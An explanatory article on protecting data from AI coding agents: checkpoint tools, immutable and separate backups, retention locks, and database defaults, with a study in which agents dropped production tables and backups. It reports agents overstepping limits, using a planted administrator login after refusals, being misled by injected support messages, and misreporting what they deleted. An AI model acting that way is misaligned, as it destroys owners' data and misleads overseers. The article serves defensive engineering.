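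Anthropic's toolkit for building agents has a narrower form of checkpointing. According to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, this feature tracks changes only when the agent uses one of three file-editing tools. It does not track files changed by shell commands, restore deleted directories or cover files on other machines. Grigorev's agent ran `terraform destroy` from a shell and deleted resources at AWS, so rewinding local files could not have restored his database.

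Docker's *Snapshots* describes similar gaps in the company's agent, which skips new files larger than 2 MiB and anything in the project that Git is set to ignore. Programmers often exclude local settings and passwords from Git, so a user may have to recreate them by hand.

Replit's checkpoints also include database contents, but Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default. Users can choose to roll back the development database too, but the production database needs a separate point-in-time restore. Someone who sees the old code restored might wrongly assume that the customers' data was too.

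### DeltaBox: restoring files and memory together

A complete copy of the files leaves out the memory of running programs. Suppose an agent loads a project's settings into memory, then changes the settings file and reloads it. If the user restores only the file, the program continues with the new settings. Restoring only the program's memory brings back the old settings but leaves the new file on disk. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a sandbox that restores files and memory to the same moment.

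DeltaBox is designed for agents that try one solution to a coding problem, return to an earlier state and try another. A search like this may need dozens of restores, so even half a second per restore adds up. DeltaBox saves only the changes, because in the searches its developers studied, a step changed on average 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the files.

For files, DeltaBox uses a stack of layers, and the agent can write only to the top one. When the agent reads a file, DeltaBox searches the layers from the top down and uses the first version it finds, which is the newest. To make a checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the top layer and puts an empty one above it. To restore, it switches back to the layers recorded at the checkpoint and adds a new empty layer on top. Changes made after the checkpoint are no longer visible, and the restore takes about the same time however far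 back the checkpoint is.

Linux already has a layered file system, but its layers are fixed when it starts, so changing them normally means closing the agent's open files and restarting its process. DeltaFS, a new file system, can switch layers while the agent is running, which takes 0.19 milliseconds during a restore. It also updates files that are already open, so that the agent doesn't keep writing to an old layer. A small edit to a large file copies only the affected 4 KB blocks.

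For memory, DeltaBox uses an operating-system function called fork, which creates a second process that shares the first one's memory until either changes it. At each checkpoint, DeltaBox forks the agent's process and freezes the new one as a template. It also saves a copy of the process to disk in the background. To restore, it stops the current process and forks the template, which stays available for another attempt. The restored process continues from the next instruction after the checkpoint. Without a record of the rollback, it may make the same mistake again.

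Forking is unsafe if a process has live network connections or several threads (parts that run at the same time). DeltaBox therefore keeps connections to the AI model in a separate process. If the agent has several threads or other programs running, DeltaBox restores them from the saved copy on disk instead of forking.

A checkpoint has to capture the agent's files and memory at the same moment. DeltaBox takes checkpoints only between actions, when the agent is not halfway through writing a file, and makes each one available only after recording both files and memory. After a restore, the agent receives no new command until both are ready.

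Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with two other agent sandboxes, E2B and CubeSandbox, which they ran on their own server. E2B and CubeSandbox each save and restore an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

| System | Mean time to make a checkpoint | Mean time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox, from a template in memory | 10.83 ms, hidden behind model inference | 1.86 ms |
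| DeltaBox, from the saved copy on disk | Same checkpoint | 9.29 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |

DeltaBox does its 10.83 milliseconds of checkpoint work while the agent is waiting for the AI model to respond, so the checkpoint doesn't delay the agent. Restores delay it briefly. E2B spent 61% of its restore time waiting for the agent to respond after the virtual machine had restarted. In the experiments on complete searches, saving and restoring took 41.5% of the running time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, compared with 1–2% with DeltaBox. Restoring by copying the original files back and repeating the agent's earlier commands took 14.2 seconds each time.

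This speed requires extra memory, because each template keeps old data that the agent has since changed. Without limits, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. To reduce memory use, DeltaBox can discard templates and use the slower copies on disk, and it can skip full checkpoints after commands that only read files. In one of the DeltaBox paper's tests, 77% of checkpoints followed such commands. To return to a skipped checkpoint, DeltaBox restores an earlier one and repeats the commands run between the two.

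Another experiment supports the case for restoring everything together, though less clearly. DAPLab's *StateFork give agents a rewind button* (2026) compared several ways of restoring an agent's environment on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Restoring only files did about as well as starting each task afresh 20 times and keeping the best attempt, which solved under 30% of tasks after more than two hours. Restoring files and memory but not the terminal session did worse. DAPLab's Waypoint restored all three, matched the 20-attempt result in under 10 minutes and eventually exceeded it.

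DAPLab attributes the poor result for partial restores to slower checkpoints and to agents becoming confused without their terminal session, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. It suggests that adding more state to a checkpoint may not help if an essential part is still missing.

DeltaBox's figures were measured in sandboxes with 8 GB of memory on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, so they can't be used to predict how long a large production database would take to restore. Restoring a shop's database would also discard any orders customers had placed since the snapshot, whereas returning one agent's search to an earlier state discards no one else's work. DeltaBox also does not restore files outside the project it manages. If the agent deletes a table on a remote database server, DeltaBox can restore the agent to the moment before it sent the command,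 but the table will still be missing.

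## What stops an agent from deleting the backups too?

Snapshots and archived logs help only if they still exist after the mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book-length guide to running such agents, requires that no credential available to an agent be able to delete, rewrite or replace recovery copies, or shorten how long the system keeps them. This includes credentials the agent can obtain from other services, so the bicycle shop's agent would break the rule if it could get an administrator's key by asking the cloud provider for one.

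*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) compared two backups of the files that hold an agent's memory, instructions and settings. One was kept under the agent's own user account and the other in storage that the account could not change. Both backups restored the files when an attack damaged only the live copies. When the attack also destroyed every backup the agent's account could change, only the protected one survived, and it restored the files exactly. The experiment was small, but more runs would probably add little because the result follows from how permissions work.

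Agents also delete backups when no attacker is involved. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small AI models routine jobs in a made-up shop's databases. With default permissions, 392 trials ended in a loss of protected data, and in 215 of them the only loss was a backup copy of the orders table, stored beside the original. In one job, the agent had to remove everything not on a list, and the list did not include the backup. In another, it had to free disk space. A backup table takes up space and no application reads it, so it is an obvious thing to remove.

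The rule has to cover credentials that an agent finds, as PocketOS's agent did, as well as those its owner provides. Kaya and colleagues gave agents restricted accounts and planted an administrator's login in a table. The agents used the login in only 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. But one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the login. Larger models may behave differently. Relying on an agent not to use a password it finds is still a risk, which a business could remove by giving that password no access to the backups.

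### Append-only permission and soft delete

A login with append-only permission can add backups but cannot change or delete existing ones. The shop's nightly backup program needs only this kind of login, so an agent that found the program's password could add unwanted files but could not delete last night's copy.

This permission is easy to set up badly. Chen and colleagues found that marking a Linux file as read-only blocked attempts to overwrite it but not attempts to delete it or put another file in its place. This was true even when the system administrator owned the file, because the right to remove a file comes from the folder that contains it. Stronger controls, such as Linux's immutable flag, blocked all six operations they tried, although an administrator can remove that flag. The stronger controls also blocked legitimate updates, which is a problem for an agent's memory but not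 for a finished backup.

If cloud storage keeps only one version of each file, a login with permission to upload files can destroy a backup by uploading another file with the same name. Old backups also have to be deleted eventually, and it is safer to let the storage service do this than to give the backup program permission to delete. The service should delete backups by age rather than keep a fixed number of copies. If it keeps only the newest 48, an agent can remove every older backup by triggering 48 new ones in an afternoon.

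Amazon's S3 file storage offers a form of soft deletion. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that when versioning is turned on, an ordinary delete request succeeds by placing a marker over the file. The file seems to be gone, and an agent could truthfully report that the request worked, but the old version is still there. A delete request that names a particular version removes that version permanently.

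An agent with permission to erase the old versions or shorten the waiting period can defeat soft deletion. The waiting period also has to be long enough for somebody to notice the deletion, and Railway's 48 hours could run out over a long weekend.

### Retention locks that nobody can override

A retention lock prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting a copy before a set date. S3's version, Object Lock, has two modes, only one of which lets a privileged user override the lock.

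In governance mode, users can delete a locked file early if they have the `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` permission and explicitly include the override in their request. Amazon's web console adds the override by default, so the lock doesn't stop an administrator who clicks "delete" there. An agent that sends commands directly has to add the override itself, but AWS's public documentation explains how. Governance mode therefore protects the backups from an agent that lacks the permission, but not from one running under an administrator's account.

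In compliance mode, nobody, not even the AWS account's root user, can delete the locked version or shorten its retention period. The only way to remove it early is to delete the whole account.

Both modes protect individual versions of a file. An agent can still upload a damaged file under the same name, and S3 will store it as the newest version, so staff have to know to restore an older one. S3 locks new files automatically only if the shop has set a default for the storage area. S3 also has legal holds, which have no end date, but anyone with permission to place one can also remove it, so a hold does not meet the rule if the agent's login has that permission.

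Amazon also uses the mode names "governance" and "compliance" for locks on other kinds of copy. According to AWS's *Amazon EBS snapshot lock concepts*, a governance lock on a disk snapshot takes effect immediately, but users with the right permission can unlock it at any time. AWS Backup, a separate service, can lock a whole vault of backups. In compliance mode, the customer can still remove the lock during a cooling-off period of at least 72 hours. After that, AWS states, neither the customer nor AWS can change or delete the vault while it contains backups. An agent with enough permission could remove the lock during the cooling-off period, so the shop should not count on it until that period ends.

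### Separate accounts, offline copies and a second approval

The shop could also keep its backups in a different account with separate logins. A thief or an agent with full control of the live account would then still have no authority over the copies. Snowflake, which sells a cloud data platform, argues that backups in the same account under the same roles are an inadequate last resort, because an agent needs broad authority to be useful. Snowflake sells locked backups as the remedy, but its reasoning fits what happened at DataTalks.Club, where one command deleted both the database and its automated snapshots.

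A separate backup account protects the backups only if access to the live account doesn't also give access to the backup account. If an administrator in the live account can assume a role in the backup account or reset its password by email, whoever controls the live account can get into both. The two accounts also need logins held by different people or on different devices, because a password manager that the agent can read may hold both.

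An offline copy, such as a tape in a cupboard or a disk that somebody unplugs after each backup, has no network connection, so no command can change it. But someone has to connect it to update it, so it is usually older than the other copies and is briefly exposed during each update. The phrase "air gap" can be misleading. AWS (2022) uses "logical air-gapped" for copies in other accounts and regions, which are still online and are separated by access rules.

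A common rule of thumb combines several of these measures. Rough Draft Atlanta's *The 2024-2025 Ransomware Surge* (2025) gives the version recommended by Veeam, which sells backup software: three copies of the data on two kinds of media, with one copy offsite, one immutable or air-gapped, and no unexpected problems when staff test a restore.

Two-person approval means that the backup service holds a dangerous request, such as deleting a vault, until a second person confirms it with their own login. The service itself has to enforce this, because another program can bypass a check built into the agent's software. Grigorev let his agent's destructive command run because the agent's explanation seemed logical, and two people could make the same mistake. Approvers should therefore review a list of what the command will delete, produced by the storage service and not by the agent.

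### Which threats does each mechanism stop?

An agent can cause damage by mistake or because it is misled by instructions that an attacker has placed in something it reads, such as a customer's support message. Kaya and colleagues included such a message, and on four of the database systems it accounted for between a third and just over half of the original data lost under restricted permissions. The agents still had those permissions because they needed them for ordinary work. A misled agent may also look for backups on purpose, whereas a mistaken one usually deletes only those it comes across.

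The table also includes a stolen administrator account and a fault or attack at the company that stores the data, neither of which requires an agent.

| Mechanism | Honest mistake | Agent misled by injected instructions | Stolen administrator account | Provider fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only permission | Protects | Protects unless the agent finds a stronger login | Fails, because the administrator can grant permission to delete | Fails |
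| Soft delete | Protects if somebody notices in time | Fails if the agent's login can erase permanently | Fails | Fails |
| Retention lock with an override | Protects unless the request includes the override | Protects unless the agent's login has the override permission | Fails | Fails |
| Retention lock without an override | Protects | Protects | Protects until the lock expires or the account closes | Fails if the provider loses the storage |
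| Separate account | Protects | Protects if no login leads from one account to the other | Protects if the stolen account has no authority over the other | Protects only if the account is with another provider |
| Offline copy | Protects | Protects while disconnected | Protects while disconnected | Protects if the shop keeps it elsewhere |
| Approval by two people | Protects if the approvers understand the request | Protects if the approvers understand the request | Fails if one administrator can turn the rule off | Fails |

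Almost any of these would have saved the shop from its agent's mistake. The nightly backup in another city protects against more of the cases in the table than the others do, because a different company holds it and it has its own password. Its main weakness is that someone could steal that password, but a lock that nobody can override would stop a thief from deleting the backup.

Provider faults are rare, but they can affect every copy a customer keeps with that provider. Daily Security Review's *Hackers Now Going Straight to the Source* describes a 2023 attack on CloudNordic, a Danish cloud provider. The attackers encrypted the main disks and the backups, and the company lost most of its customers' data.

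Attackers now routinely target backups, although most of the figures come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Veeam (2025) surveyed 1,300 organisations about ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a victim's data and demand payment. Computer Weekly's *Data resilience critical as ransomware attacks target backups* reports that 89% of the attacks in Veeam's survey targeted backup storage. Only 32% of respondents used immutable storage, according to the *Summary of the Veeam Ransomware Trends Report 2025* by Object First, which sells such storage.

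Investigators' records are better evidence than a vendor's survey, though less precise. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) draws on the 2025 cases investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. It reports that attackers often disabled or deleted backups, but gives no percentage. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) calls this "recovery denial" and describes it as a systemic shift.

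Attacks on backups don't always succeed. The security company Sophos commissioned a survey of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (Sophos, 2026) reports that 66% of those whose data the attackers encrypted used backups to recover, up from 54% a year earlier. But a company can use its backups and still get back only part of what it lost, which could explain the decline found in a survey by the analyst firm Omdia with Object First. *Ransomware attacks rise as backup recovery worsens* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that only 39% of victims in that survey recovered at least three-quarters of their data, down from 57%.

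Omdia also asked technology leaders about absolute immutability, meaning that not even a highly privileged administrator can change or delete the backups. Of those surveyed, 93% called it critical and 16% said they had it. Veeam's figure for immutable storage in general was 32%. The surveys asked different people, but the gap may also be partly because some immutable storage uses locks that an administrator can override.

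These figures are about criminals who search for backups deliberately. No comparable figure exists for agents in real production systems.

### How an immutable copy can still be useless

Every lock expires. If the shop had locked its nightly backups for seven days, the lock on the last copy with correct postcodes would have expired as designed, leaving that copy deletable before anyone connected the complaints on the ninth day.

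Most backup services encrypt what they store, so an agent that can delete an encryption key can make every backup that depends on it permanently unreadable without touching the backups themselves. The rule about credentials therefore has to cover keys as well. AWS lets customers of its most isolated vaults choose between keys that Amazon owns and keys that they manage themselves. An agent in the customer's account can't reach Amazon's keys. Customers who prefer their own should keep them under a separate login, with a long waiting period before any deletion takes effect.

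Even the strictest lock doesn't protect backups if someone closes the account that holds them. When a customer closes an AWS account, AWS suspends it for 90 days and then deletes its backups, including those in a locked vault. The customer can reopen the account during that time, but only if somebody notices the closure and can still log in. Keeping backups in a separate account adds little protection if the live account's administrator can close that account too.

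A lock can also preserve bad data. Cohesity, another seller of backup products, ran 53 families of ransomware against its own software in an isolated laboratory. Cohesity's *Ransomware vs. the last line of defense* (2026) identifies the most dangerous outcome as a backup job that finishes successfully but has saved encrypted or corrupted data. Unlike a failed job, it raises no alarm, so the backup appears usable until somebody needs to restore it.

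None of the 53 ransomware families changed an immutable snapshot in Cohesity's tests. But the lab ran the ransomware on the machines being backed up, so the result is weak evidence about what an attacker who controls the backup machines could do. Sadayappan and colleagues describe a real attack on a nine-machine Cohesity cluster in which criminals took over the hardware controls and replaced the operating system, leaving the backup data inaccessible. Software enforces the snapshots' immutability, so anyone who can replace the software or wipe the disks can get around it. The shop should treat the login for its backup hardware as one that can delete backups.

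Some locked copies are incomplete. A backup job may skip a new database that nobody added to its list, or leave out the settings needed to start the website. Locking can also make new backups fail. The owner of an AWS vault can set a minimum retention period, and the vault then rejects any new backup with a shorter one. If the shop set the minimum to 30 days but its nightly job was still set to 14, every later backup would fail, and the vault would hold only old copies.

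A complete copy can also be temporarily unusable. In AWS, a user can disable the saved image of a virtual server, which blocks a restore even from a locked vault until someone enables the image again. The data is safe, but staff who don't know about the setting could take much of an outage to find the cause. The most reliable way to find any of these faults early is to restore a copy regularly and check that the application runs on it.

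### Storage bills and permanent mistakes

Locked copies take up space until they expire, even if nobody needs them. Suppose the shop's database is 50 GB, each night's full copy is locked for 30 days, and storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month. The 30 copies take up 1,500 GB and cost $30 a month. One Friday the agent loads 500 GB of test data into the live database by mistake, and staff remove it on Monday. Three nightly backups now include the test data, which adds another 1,500 GB and doubles the shop's backup storage until those locks expire. Backups that save only changes would take up less space, but the shop still could not delete the unwanted data early.

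An extra $30 is a small price for a recoverable database, but a wrong setting can cost much more. AWS warns that if a backup in a locked vault has its retention set to "Always", the customer can never delete it and keeps paying for it. In S3, anyone with permission to set a retention period can also extend one. An agent with that permission could lock the shop's 1,500 GB for ten years, at a cost of $3,600, and in compliance mode nobody could undo the lock.

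Several measures can keep an agent from locking data for too long. AWS suggests testing retention periods in governance mode before using compliance mode. Customers can also set a maximum retention period, so that the service rejects a ten-year lock when the policy allows 30 days. If the storage area applies a default period to every new file, the agent doesn't need permission to set locks at all. With these limits, the worst outcome is 30 days of unnecessary storage.

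### When a customer asks to be erased

A harder objection is that locked backups may conflict with privacy law. A customer may ask the shop to erase their details while 30 locked backups still contain them. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people request deletion "without undue delay" in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw their consent, as Mondaq's *Right to erasure in the spotlight* explains. The shop can delete the live record the same day, but it can't edit the locked backups.

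The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, reviewed how organisations handled erasure in 2025. It reported difficulties with deleting personal data from backups and deciding how long to keep data, and found that some organisations had used ineffective anonymisation instead of deleting data (EDPB, 2026). Malta's regulator says the review involved 32 authorities and covered 764 organisations (IDPC, 2026).

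The EDPB notes that the right to erasure is not absolute, but that doesn't let a business keep everything in a vault for years. A short lock reduces the conflict, because a 30-day backup containing the customer's details expires within 30 days after the shop deletes those details from the live database. The shop also needs to keep a list of the people it has erased outside the database, so that it can erase them again if it restores an old backup. The shop's lawyers would have to judge whether a 30-day wait counts as undue delay.

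Encrypting each customer's data with its own key is a faster but partial solution. The shop encrypts each name and address with that customer's key before saving them, and stores the keys in a separate system, so the locked backups contain only the encrypted details. When a customer asks for erasure, the shop deletes their key, which makes their details unreadable in all 30 backups at once without changing any of them.

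If an agent deleted every key, the shop would lose all its customers' details in the live database and in every backup. The keys therefore need backups of their own, but a locked backup would also preserve the key of anyone who had asked for erasure. One compromise is to lock the key backups for a much shorter time, perhaps a week. The shop would then have a week to notice that its keys were missing, but erasure would take a week to become final.

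Per-person keys also don't cover details that the software stores elsewhere without encryption. A customer's phone number in a delivery note or email address in an error log would remain readable in the backups. Nor do the keys help with any unencrypted backups a business already has.

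## How much can a database undo with its default settings?

Locked and separate backups exist only if somebody sets them up before the mistake. Many databases run with their default settings, and most of those databases can't undo a change once it is final. Kaya and colleagues measured this in the experiment described earlier, in which agents deleted backup tables. They preregistered their predictions and scoring rules before the main runs.

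Each database in the experiment held a made-up shop's production data and a staging copy. One production record in 50 carried a legal hold, meaning that nobody may delete it. After each trial, a program compared the data with its earlier state rather than relying on the agent's account of what it had done. A protected record counted as permanently lost if it was missing or wrongly altered and the database's own recovery features could not restore it.

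This measure misses some damage. In one job, five orders with negative totals had broken a nightly report. In 19 of 612 trials, the agent deleted production orders but none of the protected ones, so the program recorded no loss.

### Twenty-two mistakes without an agent

In the first part of the experiment, a script rather than an AI made 22 mistakes, such as dropping a table, deleting too many rows or running a staging cleanup on production. This part used four relational databases, which store data in linked tables: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite.

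Kaya and colleagues predicted that at least 30% of the mistakes would cause permanent loss on some of these databases but not on others. Only one of the 21 mistakes they could compare did. With default settings and no backup, a mistake that permanently destroyed protected rows on one database nearly always did the same on the others.

The exception involved a transaction, a group of changes that a user can either make final (commit) or cancel together. The script opened a transaction, dropped the orders table and cancelled the transaction. The table came back on PostgreSQL and SQLite but not on MySQL or MariaDB. According to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Transactional DDL in PostgreSQL*, users can cancel almost any structural change this way, except adding or dropping a database or a tablespace (a storage location).

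According to MySQL's manual, a statement that changes the database's structure first commits any open transaction. If an agent deletes the wrong rows in an open transaction and then drops a table, the drop also makes the deletion permanent. `TRUNCATE TABLE`, which empties a table, commits open transactions in the same way. The manual calls many structural changes "atomic", meaning that a crash can't leave them half finished, but the user still can't roll them back.

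With its default settings, PostgreSQL can undo a change only before it is committed. Unless the agent or its software opens a transaction, PostgreSQL commits each statement as soon as it finishes, so the bicycle shop could not have undone its agent's single `DROP TABLE`. The agent's software could open a transaction and wait for a person to check the effect before committing, but the dropped table would stay locked during that wait, so customers could not place orders.

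### What the minimum backup restored and left behind

Kaya and colleagues then repeated the mistakes with the minimum backup that each database's documentation describes. For PostgreSQL, this was a base backup with archived logs, which allows the point-in-time recovery explained earlier. For MySQL and MariaDB, it was an export of the shop's databases plus the binary log, which records later changes. For SQLite, it was a copy of the database file.

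| Database | Mistakes that caused permanent loss without a backup | Mistakes that caused permanent loss with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 15 of 17 | None |
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 | None |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 | None |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 | None |

The backups worked in every case because an older copy contains the original rows whether the agent dropped the table, emptied it or overwrote every price. On the three databases with logs, replaying the logs also restores work done after the backup.

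The perfect score shows that the documented instructions work, but not how often a real company would recover everything. The researchers made each backup just after loading the data, and no customer placed an order between the backup and the mistake. Waiting ten minutes before restoring made no difference in these tests. SQLite has no log to replay, so a real shop using it would lose every order placed since its last backup.

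One of the scripted mistakes created a new administrator account. PostgreSQL's restore removed it because that method replaces everything on the database server, including accounts. The account survived on MySQL and MariaDB because the export covered only the shop's databases, and the server stores accounts elsewhere. No customer data was missing, but somebody could still have had full control of a server that staff believed they had returned to its earlier state. Staff who restore from a partial export need to check the list of accounts separately. Kaya and colleagues did not test a full export or a physical copy, either of which might have avoided the problem.

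### Agents on nine databases

In the second part, six small AI models worked on nine databases in 9,468 trials, with no backup beyond what each database makes by default. The models could run database statements, list the database's contents and write a report. The main comparison used 12 jobs, each worded in three ways. Four models attempted each version three times, giving 432 trials per database for each type of account.

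The table shows the share of trials with permanent loss. The default account usually had full control, while the restricted account could work with the shop's data but had fewer permissions to destroy it. The last two columns exclude trials where the agent destroyed only the backup copy of the orders table.

| Database | Default account, any protected data | Default account, original records | Restricted account, original records |
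|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | 6.2% | No user accounts |

Agents using the default account destroyed protected data in 62 trials on Cassandra and 68 on ClickHouse, about as often as on MySQL. Recovery features that were already switched on then reversed all 62 losses on Cassandra and most of those on ClickHouse.

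The first column overstates how badly the other databases did, because more than half of its losses are the 215 trials mentioned earlier in which only the backup copy of the orders table was lost. Of those, 154 came from the job whose list left out the backup. Losing a backup matters if the shop later needs it, but no customer orders were lost in these trials.

Valkey's figure depends heavily on how the researchers arranged the data. Valkey numbers its databases, and every connection starts in database 0, where the researchers had put the production data. In 23 of the 57 trials with losses, the agent meant to empty staging but ran the command without switching databases first. Another 15 losses came from a command that empties every database, so a different arrangement would not have prevented those.

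MongoDB's low figure may partly reflect the agents' incompetence, since they completed only 22% of four simple test jobs there, compared with 94% on PostgreSQL. But an agent that can't write a correct query isn't necessarily safe. On Kafka, the agents completed just 8% of those jobs and still destroyed data, because deleting a whole topic (Kafka's equivalent of a table) takes one short command.

### How much weight can these rates bear?

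The order of the databases in the middle of the table is uncertain because the 432 trials per database are repeats of 36 versions of 12 jobs, and repeats usually ended the same way. Allowing for this, the plausible range for MySQL's 15.3% is about 7% to 25%. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database, with permanent loss ranging from 3.0% to 16.8% across the four main models.

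Kaya and colleagues tested models small enough to run on a laptop, and no leading commercial model or agent product, so the rates can't be used to predict how often such an agent would destroy data. The recovery features, such as Cassandra's saving of a dropped table, work the same way whichever model or agent is used.

The results for Cassandra and ClickHouse come from an analysis that the researchers added after seeing their first results, because the recovery step in the original agent trials had not worked. They reset each database, replayed the agent's successful statements and tried to recover the data. This was a reasonable fix, since the replay reproduced the original damage in all but one of the 167 trials in the main comparison. The researchers also added the separate count of original records later. It is more informative than the planned measure because it distinguishes a lost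 order from a lost copy.

The researchers build LibreDB Studio, a database tool, and sell a related commercial product. They disclosed this and did not test their own agent. They also published the trial records so others can check the counts.

### A snapshot before every drop

Cassandra takes a snapshot of a table just before dropping or emptying it. Apache Cassandra's *Backups* explains that the database stores its data in files that it never changes. A snapshot gives each file a second name, called a hard link, and the contents stay on the disk as long as either name exists. When an agent drops the table, the original names disappear, but staff can load the data back from the snapshot.

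Cassandra's automatic snapshots cover only drops and truncations. Agents destroyed protected data on Cassandra in 83 trials of the main comparison, across both types of account. Only one of these losses was permanent. It came from an `UPDATE`, which overwrites rows without triggering a snapshot.

Owners can switch automatic snapshots off, though Apache Cassandra's configuration guide strongly advises against it. In Apache Cassandra's *Add a configuration option to disable snapshots*, the person requesting the option began with "I hate this idea" because it would allow large permanent deletions. The option was useful for software tests, in which emptying a table could otherwise time out. Apache's backup tutorial switches automatic snapshots off while demonstrating manual ones, so anyone who copies its settings into production would lose the protection.

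A separate backup is still necessary because these snapshots sit in the table's own directory. Deleting the disk, as PocketOS's agent did, would destroy both the table and its snapshots. A single `nodetool clearsnapshot` command can also remove all the snapshots. The agents in the experiment had no shell to run it in, but many real agents do. By default the snapshots never expire, so dropping a large table frees no space until somebody clears them. An agent with a shell and instructions to free disk space would therefore have a reason to clear them.

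### Eight minutes to undo a drop

ClickHouse, a database for analysing large amounts of data, delays the deletion instead. According to its documentation, staff can recover a dropped table with `UNDROP TABLE` for eight minutes by default, or eight hours in ClickHouse's cloud service. Eight minutes after the agent dropped the table at the bicycle shop, staff noticed that orders had stopped, so the default period would have been ending just as they began to investigate.

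Kaya and colleagues ran their recovery within seconds, so their 3.9% is close to the best case. If nobody had noticed the dropped tables in time, the figure could have approached the 15.7% of trials in which agents initially destroyed data. ClickHouse has no similar undo for emptied tables or for deleted and overwritten rows. Adding `SYNC` to a drop command also skips the delay.

An agent's report may not help staff act in time. Of the 739 trials in which the main set of models did damage, at least 149 ended without a usable report, usually because the agent had already used up its allowed number of turns. Some agents reported emptying the staging database when they had emptied production. Kaya and colleagues advise comparing the data itself with its earlier state to find out what to restore.

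Some products outside the experiment allow more time. PingCAP's *UNDROP TABLE* gives a default of 24 hours for restoring a dropped table in its TiDB Cloud Lake service. The command fails if a table with the same name already exists, so if an agent had created an empty orders table to get the website working, staff would have to rename or remove it before restoring the original. Snowflake's *Understanding & using Time Travel* describes a broader feature. Within a set retention period, users can restore dropped tables and whole databases, and query or clone data as it was before a particular statement. That would let them recover rows that an agent had overwritten, which neither Cassandra's snapshots nor ClickHouse's delay can do.

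### Is the change log switched on?

Point-in-time recovery needs a log of changes, and the defaults vary. MySQL keeps its binary log by default, MariaDB does not, and PostgreSQL does not archive its log unless somebody turns that on.

In the experiment, MySQL's log could not be used to rebuild the shop's data, because the researchers loaded that data with logging off and cleared the log before each trial. If a real server still had the log of every change since setup, staff could rebuild the data from the log alone. MySQL's 15.3% may therefore be too high for a new server. An older server that has deleted its early logs would still need a backup to start from.

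Valkey, which keeps its data in memory, can also log each command, but this is off by default. If the log is on and a command empties the database, staff can delete that command from the end of the log and reload the data. This works only if Valkey has not since rewritten the log to save space. Kaya and colleagues recovered the data this way in a separate test with automatic rewriting switched off.

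### Could a restricted account have done as well?

Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions its work requires. In the scripted part of the experiment, 53 mistakes caused permanent loss on the three databases that have user accounts. The restricted accounts prevented 29 of them, while the minimum backups reversed all 53. The restricted accounts did not prevent the rest because they could still delete and update rows, as ordinary applications need to, although they could not drop tables or change their structure. The same reason would apply to most businesses, but the exact shares depend on which mistakes the researchers chose to include.

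The same gap appeared with live agents. On PostgreSQL, original records were lost in 21 trials with the default account and 21 with the restricted one. Restricted accounts mostly stopped agents from dropping the backup copy. MySQL requires permission to drop tables before a user can empty one with `TRUNCATE`, so the restricted account could do neither. When the database rejected a command, some agents deleted the rows with `DELETE` instead, in 8 of 36 trials of the disk-space job on MySQL and 6 of 36 on PostgreSQL.

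Restrictions worked much better on Valkey and Kafka, where most of the losses had come from one type of command that ordinary work did not require. Agents without permission to empty a Valkey database or delete Kafka topics and records lost no original records in 432 trials on either system. On Cassandra, permission to change rows also allows emptying the table, so an owner who grants it still depends on the automatic snapshot.

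Neither the restricted accounts nor a filter designed to block dangerous commands stopped a staging cleanup from running on production. Each statement was an ordinary deletion that the account was allowed to make, and only its target was wrong. The shop's damaged postcodes were a similar case. An update triggers neither an automatic snapshot nor a delayed drop, so the shop would still have needed an older copy.

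## How does a system return to its last known good configuration?

When the bicycle shop's agent changed the address of the payment service, the shop needed to return to its last known good configuration, the latest one to pass its checks in production. Restoring the database would not have helped. Staff can return to that configuration only if they know exactly what it contained.

### What earns the label "good"?

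Staff need every past version of the settings, which they can keep in Git, and the programs that ran with those settings. Rebuilding an old program from its source code may give a different result, because the build can pick up newer versions of outside components. It is safer to store each finished build, never change it, and give any corrected build a new number. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* applies the same rule to agents' code and ties each test result to the versions of the code and the test, and to the environment in which the test ran.

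The shop's record might look like this:

| Release | Website build | Settings | Result in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 212 | 88 | Test order paid, errors normal for 24 hours |
| 42 | 213 | 88 | Test order paid, errors normal for 24 hours |
| 43 | 213 | 89 (the agent's change) | Test order failed |

The last known good configuration is release 42. Going back to build 212 but keeping settings 89 would leave checkout broken, and nobody has ever run that combination. The choice of check also matters, because release 43 would have passed if the shop had only checked that its home page loaded.

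The label can also become outdated. A release that worked in March may fail in July because the payment company has closed the old address or the shop has changed a password. Staff should periodically rerun the checks on the version they expect to return to.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike relied on old results. Its software runs on customers' Windows machines and regularly downloads files that describe new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of file could use 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. The early tests and releases accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July a new file required that value, and the software read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

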